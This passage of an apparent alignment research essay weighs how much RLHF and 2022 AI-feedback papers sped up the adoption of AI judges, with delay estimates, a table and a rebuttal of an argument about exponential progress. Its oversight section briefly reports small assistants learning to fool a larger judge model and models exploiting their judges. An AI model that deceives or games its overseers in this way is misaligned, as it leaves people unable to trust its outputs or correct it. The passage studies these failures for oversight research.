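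The two also estimated how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up progress toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Christiano guessed one to four weeks and Habryka eight to 16. These figures measure a product's effect on the whole field, so we can't use them to work out when developers would have started using AI feedback. But both estimates were in weeks or months, even though the two men's views differed greatly at the start of the argument.

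Christiano said that he and his colleagues had discussed the possibility that later models could predict human judgments without any specially collected data. So the people who developed RLHF had foreseen something like RLAIF. This possibility also means that without early RLHF, companies might have skipped collecting human preferences, because a model could have supplied preferences by the time they wanted to train on them.

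This again suggests two possibilities for the wider adoption of AI judgments as reward:

- Christiano is right that others would have filled the gap quickly. Chat assistants trained by imitation appear around the release of GPT-4, companies compete to improve them, and somebody tries a judge's score as reward. The delay is six to 12 months, or about nine.
- Habryka is right that other companies were not close. Developers start using reinforcement learning on a large scale only for math and code, where a program can check the answer, and then look for a way to extend it to writing. The delay is 18 to 24 months, or about 21.

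Moonshot's work on Kimi K2 makes the slower version plausible, since Moonshot made K2 its own critic to extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks. A company with that goal would have had a strong reason to invent AI feedback if it hadn't existed. The delay could be longer than 24 months if reinforcement learning for math and code had needed the tools and experience that RLHF teams built up.

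With even odds, the expected delay is 15 months. The two sets of estimates compare like this:

| What developers adopted | Delay without the 2022 papers | Delay without alignment-motivated RLHF as well |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written tasks and answers | None | 0–6 months |
| LLM judges for testing | 0–1 month | 3–12 months |
| AI judgments as reward | 0–10 months, about 3 | 6–24 months, about 15 |
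| A public constitution for a commercial assistant | 6–24 months | More than a year, if it appeared at all |

The delays for tasks and testing in the last column are guesses based on what each method borrowed. Self-Instruct worked with an untuned model, but its developers were trying to match InstructGPT. LLM judges would have been less useful without good chatbots to compare, and perhaps somewhat worse at judging.

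Some critics think that even small delays matter more than these figures suggest. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano from an AI safety company, argues that a small early increase in progress has large effects later because progress is exponential. This is true of the amount of progress but not of its timing. If progress follows e^(gt), a single boost of a fraction x gives:

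(1 + x) × e^(gt) = e^(g × (t + s)), where s = ln(1 + x) / g

The new curve is the old one shifted earlier by s, which doesn't depend on t. If progress doubles every year, a 10% boost moves every later date forward by about seven weeks, whether that date is one year away or ten. The lead grows only if the boost also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment. Conjecture's stronger point is that effects of a few days could add up to a considerable total if every alignment researcher ignores theirs.

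Given these estimates, Christiano could also consistently say both that his work was valuable and that others would have done it. Another commenter objected that inevitable work can't have had much effect, good or bad. Christiano answered that in most of science, people mainly have an effect by doing something sooner or differently. A year to study RLHF before every company needed it could help alignment researchers a good deal, even if it made little difference to the products companies eventually sold.

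### Using AI feedback and supervising stronger AI

Oversight research could have sped up the adoption of AI feedback without solving its original problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. The wide use of AI feedback is weak evidence that AI can help people do this, although it is sometimes taken as a sign that the research is working.

Developers mostly adopted AI feedback for work that people can evaluate. They knew it was good enough because AI labels agreed with human ones, or because users liked the resulting assistant. Neither check would be available for a task that nobody can evaluate, so a company could adopt a bad AI judge, see the scores it gives rise, and have no easy way to find out that the judge was bad.

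The judge has also usually been at least as capable as the model it trained, as GPT-4 was when it provided the feedback for Zephyr. Scalable oversight concerns the opposite case, in which the supervisor is weaker than the model. In Meta's experiment, some small assistants learned to fool a far larger model, and a weaker supervisor would presumably be easier to fool.

Looking only at methods that companies adopted creates another problem, which Project Hindsight also had. Its teams deliberately studied research that had ended up in weapons, so they could learn little about research that had failed or had not yet been used. The absence of debate and amplification from production doesn't show that they can't work. Christiano wrote that he had expected such methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. For several years, researchers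 may not have had good enough models to test them properly.

Adoption does help oversight research, but more modestly. Christiano argued that people learn more about how a method fails by building it than by reasoning about it, and that harder proposals use many of the same parts as RLHF. Developers now have those parts, along with real examples of models that exploit their judges. But he warned against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment, and wanted researchers to show which failure their work would fix.

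A larger version of sandwiching would provide better evidence. A weak judge, helped by critiques or debate, would provide the reward for a stronger model on problems the judge could not solve alone. Experts not involved in the training would then check the answers. If they found that the answers kept improving as the gap between judge and model widened, that would be some reason to trust the method with systems that no expert can check.
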